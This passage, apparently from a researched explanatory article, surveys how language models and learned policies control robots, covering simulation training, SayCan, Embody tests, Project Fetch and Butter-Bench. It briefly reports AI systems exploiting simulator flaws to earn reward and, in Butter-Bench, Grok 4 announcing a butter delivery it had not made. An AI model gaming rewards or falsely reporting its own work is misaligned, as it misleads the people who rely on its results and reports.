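The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the English phrases differ from the rivals' codes both in using ordinary words and in leaving out detail, giving only the total movement in whole centimetres and degrees. Either difference could make the training data easier to learn from. A version that wrote the movements as plain digits performed terribly, producing almost no motion, which suggests that writing movements as text isn't enough by itself. But Zha and colleagues attribute that failure to the model's tendency to predict tiny movements when the data is noisy, so the result isn't conclusive.

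The researchers also measured how far each model's predicted commands were from the recorded ones on unfamiliar robots. LAP-3B's error was 0.151, about 10% lower than the 0.168 of the rival model trained on FAST tokens. Its success rate was much higher, probably because a small error at the wrong moment is enough to make a robot miss a grasp. This is a reason to distrust claims about robot skill that rely on prediction scores alone.

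LAP-3B still needed demonstrations for harder tasks. After 20 demonstrations of hanging a roll of tape on a rack, it got about halfway through the task on average, and the rival models needed about 2.5 times as many demonstrations to do as well. Zha and colleagues haven't tested it on work that requires fast reactions or extreme precision, and the conference version limits their main claim to single-arm robots.

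LAP also complicates the idea of learning from text, because its phrases are text but come from robot recordings, not from anything people wrote. Somebody would have to operate robots to produce a library of such phrases.

### Video of people and hand-held grippers

Video of people is plentiful but contains no motor commands. Some researchers use it only to improve a model's vision. Others track the hand and treat its path as a robot movement, or follow individual points across the picture.

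π0.7 gets around the missing commands partly by using generated pictures. Video of people helps the image generator learn what a finished step looks like, and robot data teaches π0.7 which commands lead from the current view to the pictured one. This second part turned out to be fairly easy. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 learned much faster when it could see the goal, so they included goal pictures in only a quarter of its training examples.

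LAP-3B benefited from a similar exercise, in which the model compares two frames and describes how the robot moved between them. Zha and colleagues suggest applying their movement phrases to video of people, though they haven't tried it yet. Exact movements are hard to recover from such video, but a phrase like "move right 5 cm" may be close enough.

It is also unclear how much the video of people helped π0.7, because none of the reported comparisons leaves it out. In a test of the robot data, removing the 20% with the widest range of tasks made π0.7 much worse at simple new tasks, while removing a random 20% did far less harm. This supports the earlier point that the number of hours in a dataset is a poor measure of its value.

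Hand-held grippers are a compromise between video and teleoperation. A person does a task with a gripper like the robot's, and the device records its movements, so nobody has to work out how a human hand's movements correspond to a robot's. RDT2, a system trained on such recordings, worked on new robots without further training. But as Zha and colleagues point out, it relies on each new robot having the same gripper and wrist camera as the recording device. The method therefore doesn't teach a robot to cope with a different gripper.

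## Practice in simulation

People have to record demonstrations, and a robot that only copies them can't learn from its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the robot learns by trial and error instead. On a real robot this would take a long time and "probably leave broken plates on the floor" (The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, 2024), so developers often have the robot practise in a simulator first.

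### How a simulator replaces the body

A simulator is a program that calculates what would happen to a robot and the objects around it. Its core is a physics engine, which stores the position and speed of every part. At each step, typically a few milliseconds of simulated time, the engine adds up the forces from motors, gravity and contact, then updates those positions and speeds. The simulator then calculates what the robot's sensors would read. The policy receives those readings and outputs its next action, as it would on a real robot.

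Another piece of code calculates the reward. This may be 1 for success and 0 for failure, or it may include partial credit, for example for bringing a screwdriver closer to a screw. Training adjusts the policy's parameters θ to make this quantity as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[R(τ)]

Here τ is one attempt from start to finish, R(τ) is the total reward it earns, and E means the average over all the attempts a policy with parameters θ might make. Attempts differ because starting positions vary and the policy chooses its actions partly at random, which lets it find better ones by chance. Unlike the rule for imitation, the formula contains no correct action to copy.

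One way to raise a policy's average reward is to compare attempts at the same task. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts from the same starting position and succeeds twice, for an average of 0.25. The training program subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives about +1.7 for a success and −0.6 for a failure. It then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. The rewards don't identify which actions mattered, but over many attempts the useful ones appear more often in successes. If all eight attempts fail, every adjusted reward is zero and the policy doesn't change.

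This method needs a huge number of attempts, so developers run many copies of the simulated robot at once. If 4,000 copies each move at the speed of a real robot, together they gain more than five months of practice in an hour. The program can also put a dropped object back instantly.

### When the assumed friction is wrong

A policy can come to depend on the simulator's errors. Suppose a gripper with two parallel jaws has to lift a half-kilogram screwdriver, which weighs 4.9 newtons. If each jaw presses with a force of N newtons, friction can support up to 2μN newtons, where μ is the friction coefficient, so the gripper holds the screwdriver if 2μN is at least 4.9.

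If the simulator sets μ to 0.5, a force of 4.9 newtons per jaw is just enough. If the reward also includes a small penalty for force, to protect the motors, the policy might settle on 5.4 newtons, a margin of 10%. This grip succeeds every time in simulation. But if the real handle is slightly oily and μ is only 0.3, friction can hold just 3.2 newtons and the screwdriver falls.

Domain randomization guards against this by changing the simulator's physics from one attempt to the next. Suppose each attempt uses a different μ between 0.25 and 0.7. If dropping the screwdriver reduces the reward much more than squeezing harder does, a policy that can't sense friction will learn to squeeze hard enough for the whole range, which takes 9.8 newtons. The real, oily handle falls within that range, and with this grip, friction can hold 5.9 newtons, enough to keep the screwdriver from slipping.

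The average in the formula now covers different simulated worlds as well as different attempts. Developers vary masses and delays for the same reason. A policy that has practised with delayed sensor readings, for example, won't rely on reacting instantly.

The drawback is that the policy squeezes twice as hard as the original handle requires. If the range extended down to a μ of 0.05, the policy would need 49 newtons, enough to crush a paper cup. Choosing sensible ranges is therefore important.

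### Racing drones against champions

Developers can also use real measurements to make the simulator more accurate. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues did this for Swift, an autonomous racing drone, in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). Swift's policy was a small two-layer network that set the drone's total thrust and rates of rotation, the same commands that human pilots give. Training rewarded the policy for moving towards the next gate and keeping that gate in the camera's view. Swift used no language model or pilot demonstrations.

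Kaufmann and colleagues first trained a policy in an ordinary simulation, then used it to fly a drone around the real track while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's exact position. The recordings showed where the simulator's predictions were wrong and how far off the drone's own position estimates were. They built statistical models of both kinds of error, added them to the simulator and trained the policy further.

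Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. Three human champions had a week to practise. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time. Fifteen wins in 25 races are too few to prove that Swift was the better racer, but it was clearly at their level.

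Swift had some physical advantages. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it had an inertial sensor, while the pilots couldn't feel their drones accelerate. But its camera took only 30 pictures a second, and theirs took 120.

Swift's skill was also narrow. The corrections to the simulator came from flights on that track, and a change in lighting could make its vision fail. It had no information about its opponent, and four of its ten losses came from collisions with the other drone. Human pilots could hit something at full speed and keep flying if the drone still worked, but Swift had never trained to recover from a crash.

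### A language model sets up the practice

Engineers wrote Swift's reward and corrected its simulator. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) gave much of the equivalent work to GPT-4. GPT-4 receives a description of the task, the simulator's code and an instruction to keep the robot safe and its movements smooth. It writes several reward functions as code, and a training program produces a policy from each. GPT-4 then uses the policies' results to write better rewards.

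Next, software tests the best policy in simulation, changing one physical quantity at a time to find the range over which the policy still works. GPT-4 receives these ranges, chooses which quantities to randomize and usually narrows the limits. For example, it chose low values for the bounciness of surfaces because the task didn't involve bouncing. It proposes 16 sets of limits, each used to train new policies, but never controls the robot itself.

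Ma and colleagues tested the policies on a small four-legged robot, which had to run along a five-metre track at 2 metres per second. Every policy in this table used the reward function GPT-4 wrote, except the human-designed one.

| How the researchers set the randomization | Average speed on the real robot |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, given the tested ranges | 1.66 m/s |
| Human-designed, with a human-designed reward | 1.32 m/s |
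| No randomization | 1.21 m/s |
| Random choice within the tested ranges | 0.98 m/s |
| GPT-4, without the tested ranges | 0.09 m/s |

The comparison with random choice best measures what GPT-4's knowledge contributed, because both methods started from the same ranges. Without those tested ranges, that knowledge was nearly useless, and 15 of the 16 policies moved so jerkily and dangerously that the researchers scored them as zero. GPT-4 could identify friction as important for a running robot, but it needed simulator results to find suitable values for this robot.

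The method also worked for a robot hand with 16 joints, which had to turn a cube as far as possible in 20 seconds. GPT-4's policies turned it 4.7 radians on average and 9.4 at best, compared with an average of 3.2 for the human-designed policy. However, some of GPT-4's policies dropped the cube before time was up, which the human-designed one never did, and the researchers had to try them all on the real hand to find the best one.

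### A general-purpose model practises

GPT-4 set up practice for other networks but did not learn from it. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a general-purpose model practise instead. Their training system, PEAR, used reinforcement learning in simulation to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open 27-billion-parameter model that reasons in words before it answers. They used no human demonstrations or data from real robots.

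In each round, the model receives camera images and the position of each end effector. It reasons about the task and outputs how far each end effector should move and turn, in centimetres and radians. Inverse kinematics and the arm's controller carry out the move, and the next round starts once the arm is still. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the simulator reports success and 0 otherwise.

The untrained model succeeded in only 1.6% of attempts on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a single robot arm. At a success rate of 2%, only about 15% of groups of eight attempts would include a success, and the model would learn nothing from the rest. Tang and colleagues therefore began training on the three parts of LIBERO where the model sometimes succeeded, and left out the fourth, which has the longest tasks. This raised the model's success rate on the long tasks from 0.4% to 39.0%, even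 though it hadn't practised them. They then added the long tasks to the training, and its success rate on all 40 tasks rose to 74.4%.

The final stage used a different simulator and a two-armed robot. The model practised picking up objects and using a set square to push three blocks into line. In all, training used about 348,000 attempts, not counting the groups that the program discarded. If each attempt took a minute and a half, one real robot would need about a year of non-stop work, and somebody would have to reset the table every time.

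The researchers then tested the model on a real two-armed robot of a type not in its training. The original model failed all 30 trials, and a version trained only on LIBERO succeeded in seven. The fully trained model succeeded in 18, with 12 successes in 20 attempts to pick something up and six in ten attempts to line up the blocks. With so few trials, its true success rate could be from about 42% to 75%. It picked up a screw both times it tried, though no trial involved driving one. In six of its 12 failures it used all 25 rounds it was allowed, and in two it knocked over an air pump.

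Practice seems to have made the PEAR model more flexible than π0.5, a Physical Intelligence VLA trained to imitate demonstrations. π0.5 succeeds in 96.9% of attempts on the standard LIBERO tasks, well above the PEAR model. But when researchers kept a familiar scene and changed the task, π0.5 succeeded in only 0.75% of attempts, compared with 57.4% for the PEAR model. π0.5 tended to repeat the task it had learned in that scene.

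The two models also differ in design, so this doesn't prove that demonstrations make a robot rigid. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) describes a nine-billion-parameter model trained on successful demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. The model plans what the robot should do, and other software carries out the movements. Its success rate on LIBERO-PRO, the collection of altered tasks that includes the one above, rose from 18.1% to 71.0%.

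The PEAR model had limited success on tasks it had not practised. On RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks that were all new to it, it succeeded in 37.3% of attempts, up from 5.4% before training. On the full set of RoboDojo tasks, it succeeded in only 21 of 540 attempts. Fifteen of those successes came in 20 attempts at the two tasks Tang and colleagues had used in its final stage of training, and the other six came in 520 attempts at the remaining tasks. More than two-thirds of all its attempts ended because the record of images and reasoning had filled the model's available memory.

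### From text to skill through practice

DrEureka and PEAR suggest that written knowledge can help produce physical skill by setting up the practice that teaches it. DrEureka used written knowledge to design the reward and choose what to randomize. In PEAR, written knowledge helped the model understand the instruction and a written description of the robot's axes and cameras. Pretraining also made the model just good enough to succeed occasionally, and without those rare successes it would have had nothing to learn from.

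The two experiments produced different kinds of skill. DrEureka's policies learned to control legs and fingers directly, which requires what Stanley and Krakauer call motor acuity. The PEAR model mainly learned to judge where the gripper should go next, because the arm's own controller handled the movement. The model also still had to reason about every move, and its success rate on LIBERO fell from 74.4% to 21.9% when Tang and colleagues turned down its reasoning effort. At full effort, each round of reasoning takes about 4.3 seconds on a very fast processor, which is far too slow to catch a slipping screwdriver.

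Neither experiment tested a text-only model. Qwen3.8-27B takes images as input, and GPT-4's training data included some images. GPT-4's task in DrEureka involved only words, code and numbers, so a text-only model could plausibly do it, but PEAR's approach depends on images of the table.

A policy trained entirely in simulation has in a sense learned from text, because a simulator consists of code, equations and tables of numbers, which all count as text on the strict definition. However, a computer had to run that text as a program for the policy to learn from it. A sceptic can object that the physical knowledge came from the simulator and not from text, and this objection is stronger when the simulator needs measurements of a particular machine, as Swift's did.

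Swift also shows that this route doesn't require a language model, since engineers can supply the written knowledge themselves. A language model could save them much of that work, and Berman and colleagues let chat models try the whole job, including training their own controllers. In the opinion essay *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder predicts that robots will learn as language models do, first by large-scale imitation and then by reinforcement learning in simulation. PEAR didn't imitate robot data, although its base model had already learned to imitate an enormous amount of text.

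### How far simulation differs from reality

A direct way to measure the sim-to-real difference is to compare results for the same policy in both settings.

| Test | In simulation | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| PEAR, picking up an object | 71.2% | 60% (12 of 20) |
| PEAR, lining up blocks | 78.8% | 60% (6 of 10) |
| DrEureka, balancing on a yoga ball | 10.7 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

The PEAR results fell by 11 and 19 percentage points. These figures are rough because the real trials were few and used a different robot from the simulated one, so the true drop could be close to zero or considerably larger. Tang and colleagues don't describe randomizing friction or mass. The model may have needed this less than Swift or DrEureka's robots did, because it could observe the result of each move before choosing the next.

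In DrEureka's yoga-ball test, a four-legged robot stayed on the ball longer in reality than in simulation. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to the wide range of physical conditions and disturbances in the simulator. The real robot also wore a loose strap to stop it from falling.

Tests in simulation can even rank policies in the wrong order. In *PROC4GEM*, Lin, Humplik and colleagues (2025) used only simulated data to train two policies that steered a four-legged robot as it pushed a trolley to a named piece of furniture. One was a version of Google's Gemini, and the other used an existing design called SPOC. In a simulated copy of the test room, SPOC succeeded in 59.6% of attempts and Gemini in 53.0%. In the real room, Gemini did much better from the harder starting positions. It also got the trolley to a large toy giraffe, a kind of target absent from the training data, in seven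 of ten attempts, while SPOC never did. Gemini's pretraining probably helped it cope with things that the simulator left out.

### Contact, soft materials and scoring

Goldberg's point that contact is hard to simulate applies especially to driving a screw, because the outcome depends on friction along the thread and on how the wood gives way. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, describe current methods of reinforcement learning in simulation as "brittle and task-specific". Engineers must design rewards, training schedules and demonstrations for each new task.

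Soft materials and fluids are also difficult to model. A rigid block has six degrees of freedom, but a shirt can bend at thousands of points, and water can split into any number of drops. MIT's *Precision home robots learn with real-to-sim-to-real*, an article about a 2024 system that practises in a digital copy of a user's home, lists deformable objects and liquids among those still hard to simulate.

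A simulator doesn't always have to model such things accurately, though. DrEureka's simulator couldn't faithfully reproduce how a yoga ball squashes and bounces, yet the robot trained in it stayed on a real ball outdoors for more than four minutes, even as the ball lost air. A balancing robot can keep correcting small errors, but a robot driving a screw can strip the head before it has time to adjust.

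Some tasks are also hard to score. A simulator tracks the position of every block, so it can easily check whether three are in line, but it is much harder to write a test for whether a coat of paint looks neat. A faulty test is worse than none, because training favours whatever earns the reward. Einsia AI (2026), in a press release for a collection of 10,807 simulated tasks, warns that AI systems can exploit a simulator's flaws instead of completing the task, for example by passing through solid objects. The company says it checks its environments for such faults. A model trained on data from these environments improved its success rate on 500 new tasks from 0.8% to 21.2%.

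Practice on real robots avoids errors in simulated physics. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* describes a system in which AI coding agents write control programs, test them on real arms and keep the changes that help. The robots learned to cut zip ties and push graphics cards into their slots, and reached a 99% success rate when allowed up to eight attempts at each step. If the attempts were independent, a 44% success rate per attempt would be enough to reach 99% within eight. The method needs equipment that can check each result and reset the scene.

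## What a chat model can do at each level of robot control

The PEAR model got better at moving an arm through practice, which most chat models have not had. Anyone who connects a chat model to a robot therefore has to choose a control interface that suits what the model can already do. The first researchers to try this kept the language model at the top level, where it decided what the robot should do, and used existing software to control the movement.

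### Choosing and scripting ready-made skills

In 2022, Google researchers used PaLM, a text-only model with 540 billion parameters, to direct a one-armed wheeled robot in an office kitchen. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, called SayCan. The robot already had 551 skills, such as "pick up the sponge", so PaLM only had to put them in a useful order.

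PaLM had no view of the kitchen, so it could easily propose something impossible, such as vacuuming up a spilled drink when the robot had no vacuum cleaner. SayCan prevents this by multiplying two probabilities for each skill. The first, from PaLM, is how likely the skill's name is to come next in a text that begins with the user's request. The second comes from a separate network, called a value function, which uses the camera image to estimate how likely the skill is to work from the robot's current position. The robot carries out the skill with the highest product. SayCan then adds that skill's name to the text and repeats the calculation until "done" scores highest.

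Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. PaLM might give "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. If the value function scores them at 0.05 and 0.9, the products are 0.025 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

Human raters judged whether each plan was right and, separately, whether the robot completed the task.

| Test | Correct plan | Task completed |
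|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen where the robot had trained, 101 requests | 84% | 74% |
| Real kitchen, same requests | 81% | 60% |
| Tasks with drawers, 21 requests | 100% | 33% |

In the drawer tasks, PaLM planned everything correctly, but the robot still failed two times out of three because its drawer skills broke down when it had to use several in a row. Both the value functions and the language model affected the results. Without the value functions, only 67% of the plans in the mock kitchen were correct. When Ahn and colleagues replaced PaLM with FLAN, a smaller language model, the same robot completed 61% of the tasks there instead of 74%. SayCan is good evidence that a text-only model can plan household errands, but PaLM could not help the robot move a stuck drawer.

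A model that picks from a list also can't choose an action that isn't on it, such as moving a can slightly to the right. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) instead had OpenAI's Codex, a language model specialised in code, write short programs. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes this as the step from selecting skills to writing the policy itself. The prompt contained a few example instructions with matching Python code, and Codex wrote new programs that called existing functions for locating objects and moving the robot. For "move rightwards until you see the apple", it wrote a loop that checks the camera and keeps the robot moving. When asked to do the same thing faster, it doubled the speed.

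Codex finished writing the loop before the robot moved. The loop then ran at the computer's speed, so it didn't matter how long Codex took.

Liang and colleagues compared these programs with CLIPort, a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations, in a simulation with coloured blocks and bowls. On familiar tasks that required spatial reasoning, CLIPort succeeded 97% of the time and the programs 89%. On unfamiliar ones, the programs succeeded 62% of the time and CLIPort almost never did. Codex didn't have to work out how to grasp anything, because somebody had already written the function that picks up an object and puts it down. The team also tried the method on real robots but didn't measure success rates there.

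Four years later, the survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) still calls physical grounding the central bottleneck for code that controls robots. A program consists of exact symbols, but contact and calibration vary continuously and unpredictably.

### Too slow to balance

Berman and colleagues tested how low a level of robot control a chat model can handle. Their test suite, Embody, covers twelve models from five companies, and half the models are Anthropic's own. Most combinations of model and task had only 35 trials, so small differences between models mean little.

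The most obvious obstacle at the bottom is time. A standing robot that makes no corrections falls like a pole balanced on its end. If its weight is centred at a height h above its feet, a small tilt θ₀ grows roughly as

θ(t) = θ₀ · cosh(t·√(g/h)),

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. For a small humanoid with h = 0.7 metres, a tilt of one degree becomes 30 degrees in about 1.1 seconds. At the 83 corrections a second that a legged robot needs, the tilt grows by only about 0.1% between one correction and the next. A chat model would send its first correction to a robot that was already on the floor.

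A chat model takes longer to answer when it processes images or reasons at length. Berman and colleagues report that answers without extended reasoning usually took 2 to 8 seconds with text-only input and 5 to 15 seconds with one or two images. With a high reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds, and sometimes up to three minutes.

In the tests with legged robots, the researchers therefore paused the simulator while the model worked out its next action. Nobody can pause a real robot during a fall, so the results show what these models could do if they answered 200 to 400 times faster. The arm tests ran without a pause.

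### Setting the motors directly

Even with all the time they needed, the models controlled legged robots poorly. Opus 4.6 could keep a four-legged robot balanced by setting its motor forces at each time step, but couldn't make it stand up. No model ever got the humanoid up from a collapsed position, whether it sent direct commands, wrote a program or trained a controller. Newer models kept the humanoid balanced for longer when it started out standing.

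For direct control of the arm, the model only had to specify how the gripper should move, and software worked out the joint angles. After each movement, the model received a camera image and force readings from the gripper. It attempted 40 kitchen tasks from LIBERO, such as putting a plate on the stove, five times each. Success rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had the best result, with 11 successes in 200 attempts.

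These rates understate how well the models performed individual movements. The arm has to reach the right object, line up with it, grasp it, carry it and set it down, so a 56% success rate at each step would give only 5.5% overall. Opus 4.6 reached, touched and grasped objects much more often than Anthropic's older models, though it seldom finished a task.

The PEAR model was about as bad at LIBERO before its training, but completed most of the tasks afterwards. Although the two tests differed in detail, the comparison suggests that much of what these chat models lacked was practice.

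### Writing or training a controller

The models did much better with the four-legged robot when they wrote a Python program to set the motor forces. Programs by Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview balanced it for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues consider long enough to demonstrate stable balance. Google's Gemini 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote similarly strong programs but were far behind when they had to choose the motor commands themselves. The pause had removed the time pressure, so speed doesn't explain the difference. The programs probably did better because they apply one rule consistently, while a model choosing each command has to get hundreds of separate decisions right.

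Few of these programs worked robustly the first time, and the models needed several tries, with the robot reset in between. When the robot started in random positions, including on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

Code for balancing a pole is all over the web, so the models could simply have remembered solutions. To check this, Berman and colleagues invented TwinFlipper, a game in which two pinball flippers have to keep a ball in the air for as long as possible. Older and newer Claude models did about equally well on their first attempts at TwinFlipper and pole balancing, but the newer ones then learned more from their failures. In-context learning therefore seems to account for much of the progress between generations, at least on simple machines.

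The models could also train a controller by reinforcement learning. They had to write the reward, choose the network and plan the training within 90 minutes for the simple machines or four hours for the legged robots. On the simple machines, nearly all of them did worse this way than with a hand-written program. GPT-5.4 was the exception on TwinFlipper, where it was the only model to train a good policy consistently.

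This was a harder job than GPT-4 had in DrEureka, where people had set up the rest of the training process. The models also had little simulated practice to work with, since by default they could run only up to 32 copies of the robot at once. At the speed of a real robot, that gives about five days of practice in four hours, far less than thousands of copies would give. The poor results may therefore be partly due to the limits of the test.

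### Steering a robot that can already walk

When the four-legged robot comes with a trained walking controller, the model sends only a forward speed, a sideways speed and a rate of turn, and the controller moves the 12 joints. A forward-facing camera sends back a picture from time to time.

Berman and colleagues gave the models eleven navigation tasks, including mazes, obstacle courses and finding the way home after the markers had disappeared. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 at best, and Opus 4.6 about 40. The models often managed simple trips to a visible goal but did badly when they had to keep track of the robot's position or plan a long route in advance. In one task, they saw a map of an L-shaped hallway and had to give the whole sequence of commands at once, with no camera. They improved after a few practice runs, but on a longer course Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 never succeeded,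 even after 20.

The researchers also tried several visual aids, most of which made little difference or helped only some models. A compass reading, given in text as a number of degrees, improved the score of every model they tested. The models evidently had trouble telling which way the robot was facing, and the reading partly fixed that.

Trials on a real robot of the same type went wrong in similar ways. The models could find a table marked with a large blue X about eight metres away, but many stopped too far from it. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, steered the robot towards the table's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped it. Opus 4.6 classed a small rubbish bin as out of the way, and the robot walked into it and dragged it along for a couple of metres.

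No model could complete one loop of the office corridors using the camera alone, whatever help the researchers gave it. Some passed the opening to the next corridor without turning. Others incorrectly inferred that they had already turned into it, then turned again and went the wrong way. The robot's legs worked throughout, so a ready-made walking controller isn't enough for a task that people find trivial. These trials were informal, though, without the numbers of the simulated tests.

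### Supervising a VLA

In another test, the arm came with a trained controller, a VLA called MolmoAct. MolmoAct proposed each movement, which the chat model could accept, change or replace. Every chat model completed far more LIBERO tasks this way than by controlling the arm directly.

But every model did substantially worse than MolmoAct did alone, so the article's summary overstates the result when it says that the best supervisors "close most of the gap". Mythos Preview, which had the best results in direct control, fell further below MolmoAct's performance than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did because it overrode good suggestions too often.

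Supervision is more useful on tasks that are too hard for the VLA alone. Berman and colleagues wrote three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed in their baseline trials. Several chat models improved on that, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant share of them. Each model had only 36 attempts, and because the baseline was zero, even one success counted as an improvement.

A good supervisor has to recognise when the suggestions it receives are unreliable. Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted MolmoAct's suggestions about as often on the new tasks, where MolmoAct was failing, as on the familiar ones. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 followed MolmoAct closely on familiar tasks and much less on the new ones, though they could often detect a problem before they were able to correct it.

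### A pointer on the camera image

A much smaller change to the interface also greatly improved direct control of the arm. The researchers put a red X on the image from the gripper's camera. The model could move the X to any point and get the name and distance of the object there. In five attempts at each of ten tasks, Mythos Preview's successes rose from three (6%) to 16 (32%). Every other model improved a lot too.

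The model's knowledge was the same before and after, so it must have known roughly what to do but lacked an exact distance. Vision encoders in VLAs seem to miss the same kind of detail. Extra images, in the form of depth maps and labelled outlines of the objects, made almost no difference. A simulator can supply perfect distances, but a real robot would need a depth camera and software to identify the objects, and both make mistakes.

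In another experiment, Berman and colleagues replaced the camera image with a description written by Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models made more progress with the description than with the image, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse with the description. A text-only model with a separate program to describe the scene might therefore be at only a modest disadvantage on tasks like these. This is far from certain, because all the models tested had trained on images.

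### Programming a robot dog

Before a model can steer a robot, someone has to connect the two, which can be surprisingly difficult. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment in which eight of the company's staff, none of them robotics experts, tried to make robot dogs fetch beach balls. Only four of them could use Claude.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its main advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors, where online instructions conflicted and some were wrong. The other team rejected the easiest method after reading incorrect claims about it, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint. The team without Claude was quicker at some other jobs, including writing a program to drive the robot.

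The team with Claude's help still made mistakes. It told the robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. There were only two teams, so some of the difference in speed may have come from who was on them.

Claude Opus 4.1, the model available at the time, couldn't even connect to the robot by itself. Ten months later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gave the programming tasks to Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved the model's commands.

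| | Time for the four tasks that both teams had completed | Code written in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 1,136 lines |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 10,309 lines |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | 1,045 lines |

Opus 4.7 was consistent over three trials, so this probably wasn't luck. But the four tasks were software work, such as reading the camera and laser scanner, and the manufacturer's software controlled the robot's walking. A model can write code much faster than people can type it.

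Opus 4.7 still couldn't bring the ball back. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with poor control. Neither human team had managed to program the robot to do this. People succeeded when they steered the robot by hand, because they could see the ball drifting and adjust the next nudge. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of it. Ilie and colleagues think, but haven't shown, that current Claude models could do the same with more time and better supporting software.

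### Passing the butter

*Butter-Bench*, a test by the company Andon Labs, is evidence that an easy interface is not enough for a model to do well, though the results so far might suggest otherwise. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose a robot that is very easy to control, a small wheeled machine with a camera, a laser scanner and a tray. The model can tell it to drive, turn or go to a point on a map, and navigation software finds the path and avoids obstacles. The model can also exchange messages with people in the office.

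Each model had five attempts at each of six tasks. Three people did the same tasks with the same controls, without knowing the layout of the building beforehand. These are the results for the three best models:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which one holds butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
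| Notice that the user has moved | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the user takes the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in short stages | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Most of the failures had nothing to do with motor skill. No model noticed that the user had left their desk. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter, and six seconds later it returned to its charger. When the robot could travel only four metres at a time, models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, regardless of the walls. Sharrock and colleagues attributed Opus 4.1's 60% on that task to luck, because repeated failures happened to move the robot round the corner.

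They also tested Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained further for reasoning about physical scenes. It averaged 27%, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with five attempts per task, the order of the models is uncertain.

Butter-Bench used models from 2025, and there don't seem to be any published scores for later ones. The closest recent equivalent is a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. According to Laurente-Ticong in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, the test was released on 25 November 2026 and has nine models control a simulated Unitree G1, the same humanoid that none of the Embody models could get off the floor. The model writes code to direct the robot, and a separate controller keeps it balanced. Each model gets five practice runs per task.

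The nine models scored from 29.1 to 71.0 out of 100, including partial credit. All of them got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts and could play a toy piano. But no model got any laundry into a washing machine, and the models placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. When they managed to put a box on a shelf, it was always by pressing it between the robot's palms, without closing the fingers.

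These models are newer than the ones in Embody, so the improvement isn't all due to the balance controller. The average also depends heavily on how many tasks require grasping. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* makes a similar point about RoboDojo. GPT-6 Astra had trouble with precise movements but briefly ranked first there because enough of the tasks tested general knowledge.

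Laurente-Ticong describes a cleaner comparison, run by Robocurve, that kept the model the same. Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands in a single answer. It succeeded in all ten attempts, with a median of four minutes. The sample is small, but a difference this large would be unlikely by chance.

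### Does the controller do the real work?

A sceptic could argue that the ready-made controller deserves the credit for many of these successes. When a chat model walks a robot dog to a table, it supplies a speed and a direction, and a separately trained network moves the legs. MolmoAct is stronger evidence for this objection, since it did better on familiar tasks without the chat model.

This correctly explains where the motor acuity comes from, but the chat model can still contribute to the robot's performance. Researchers can measure that contribution by changing the model and keeping the same controller. SayCan's robot completed more tasks with PaLM than with FLAN, and the robot dog scored higher with Mythos Preview than with Opus 4.6, although its walking controller was the same. In the tests with Python programs, the models also wrote their own balance controllers, so a chat model can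 supply some of the motor acuity for a four-legged robot in simulation.

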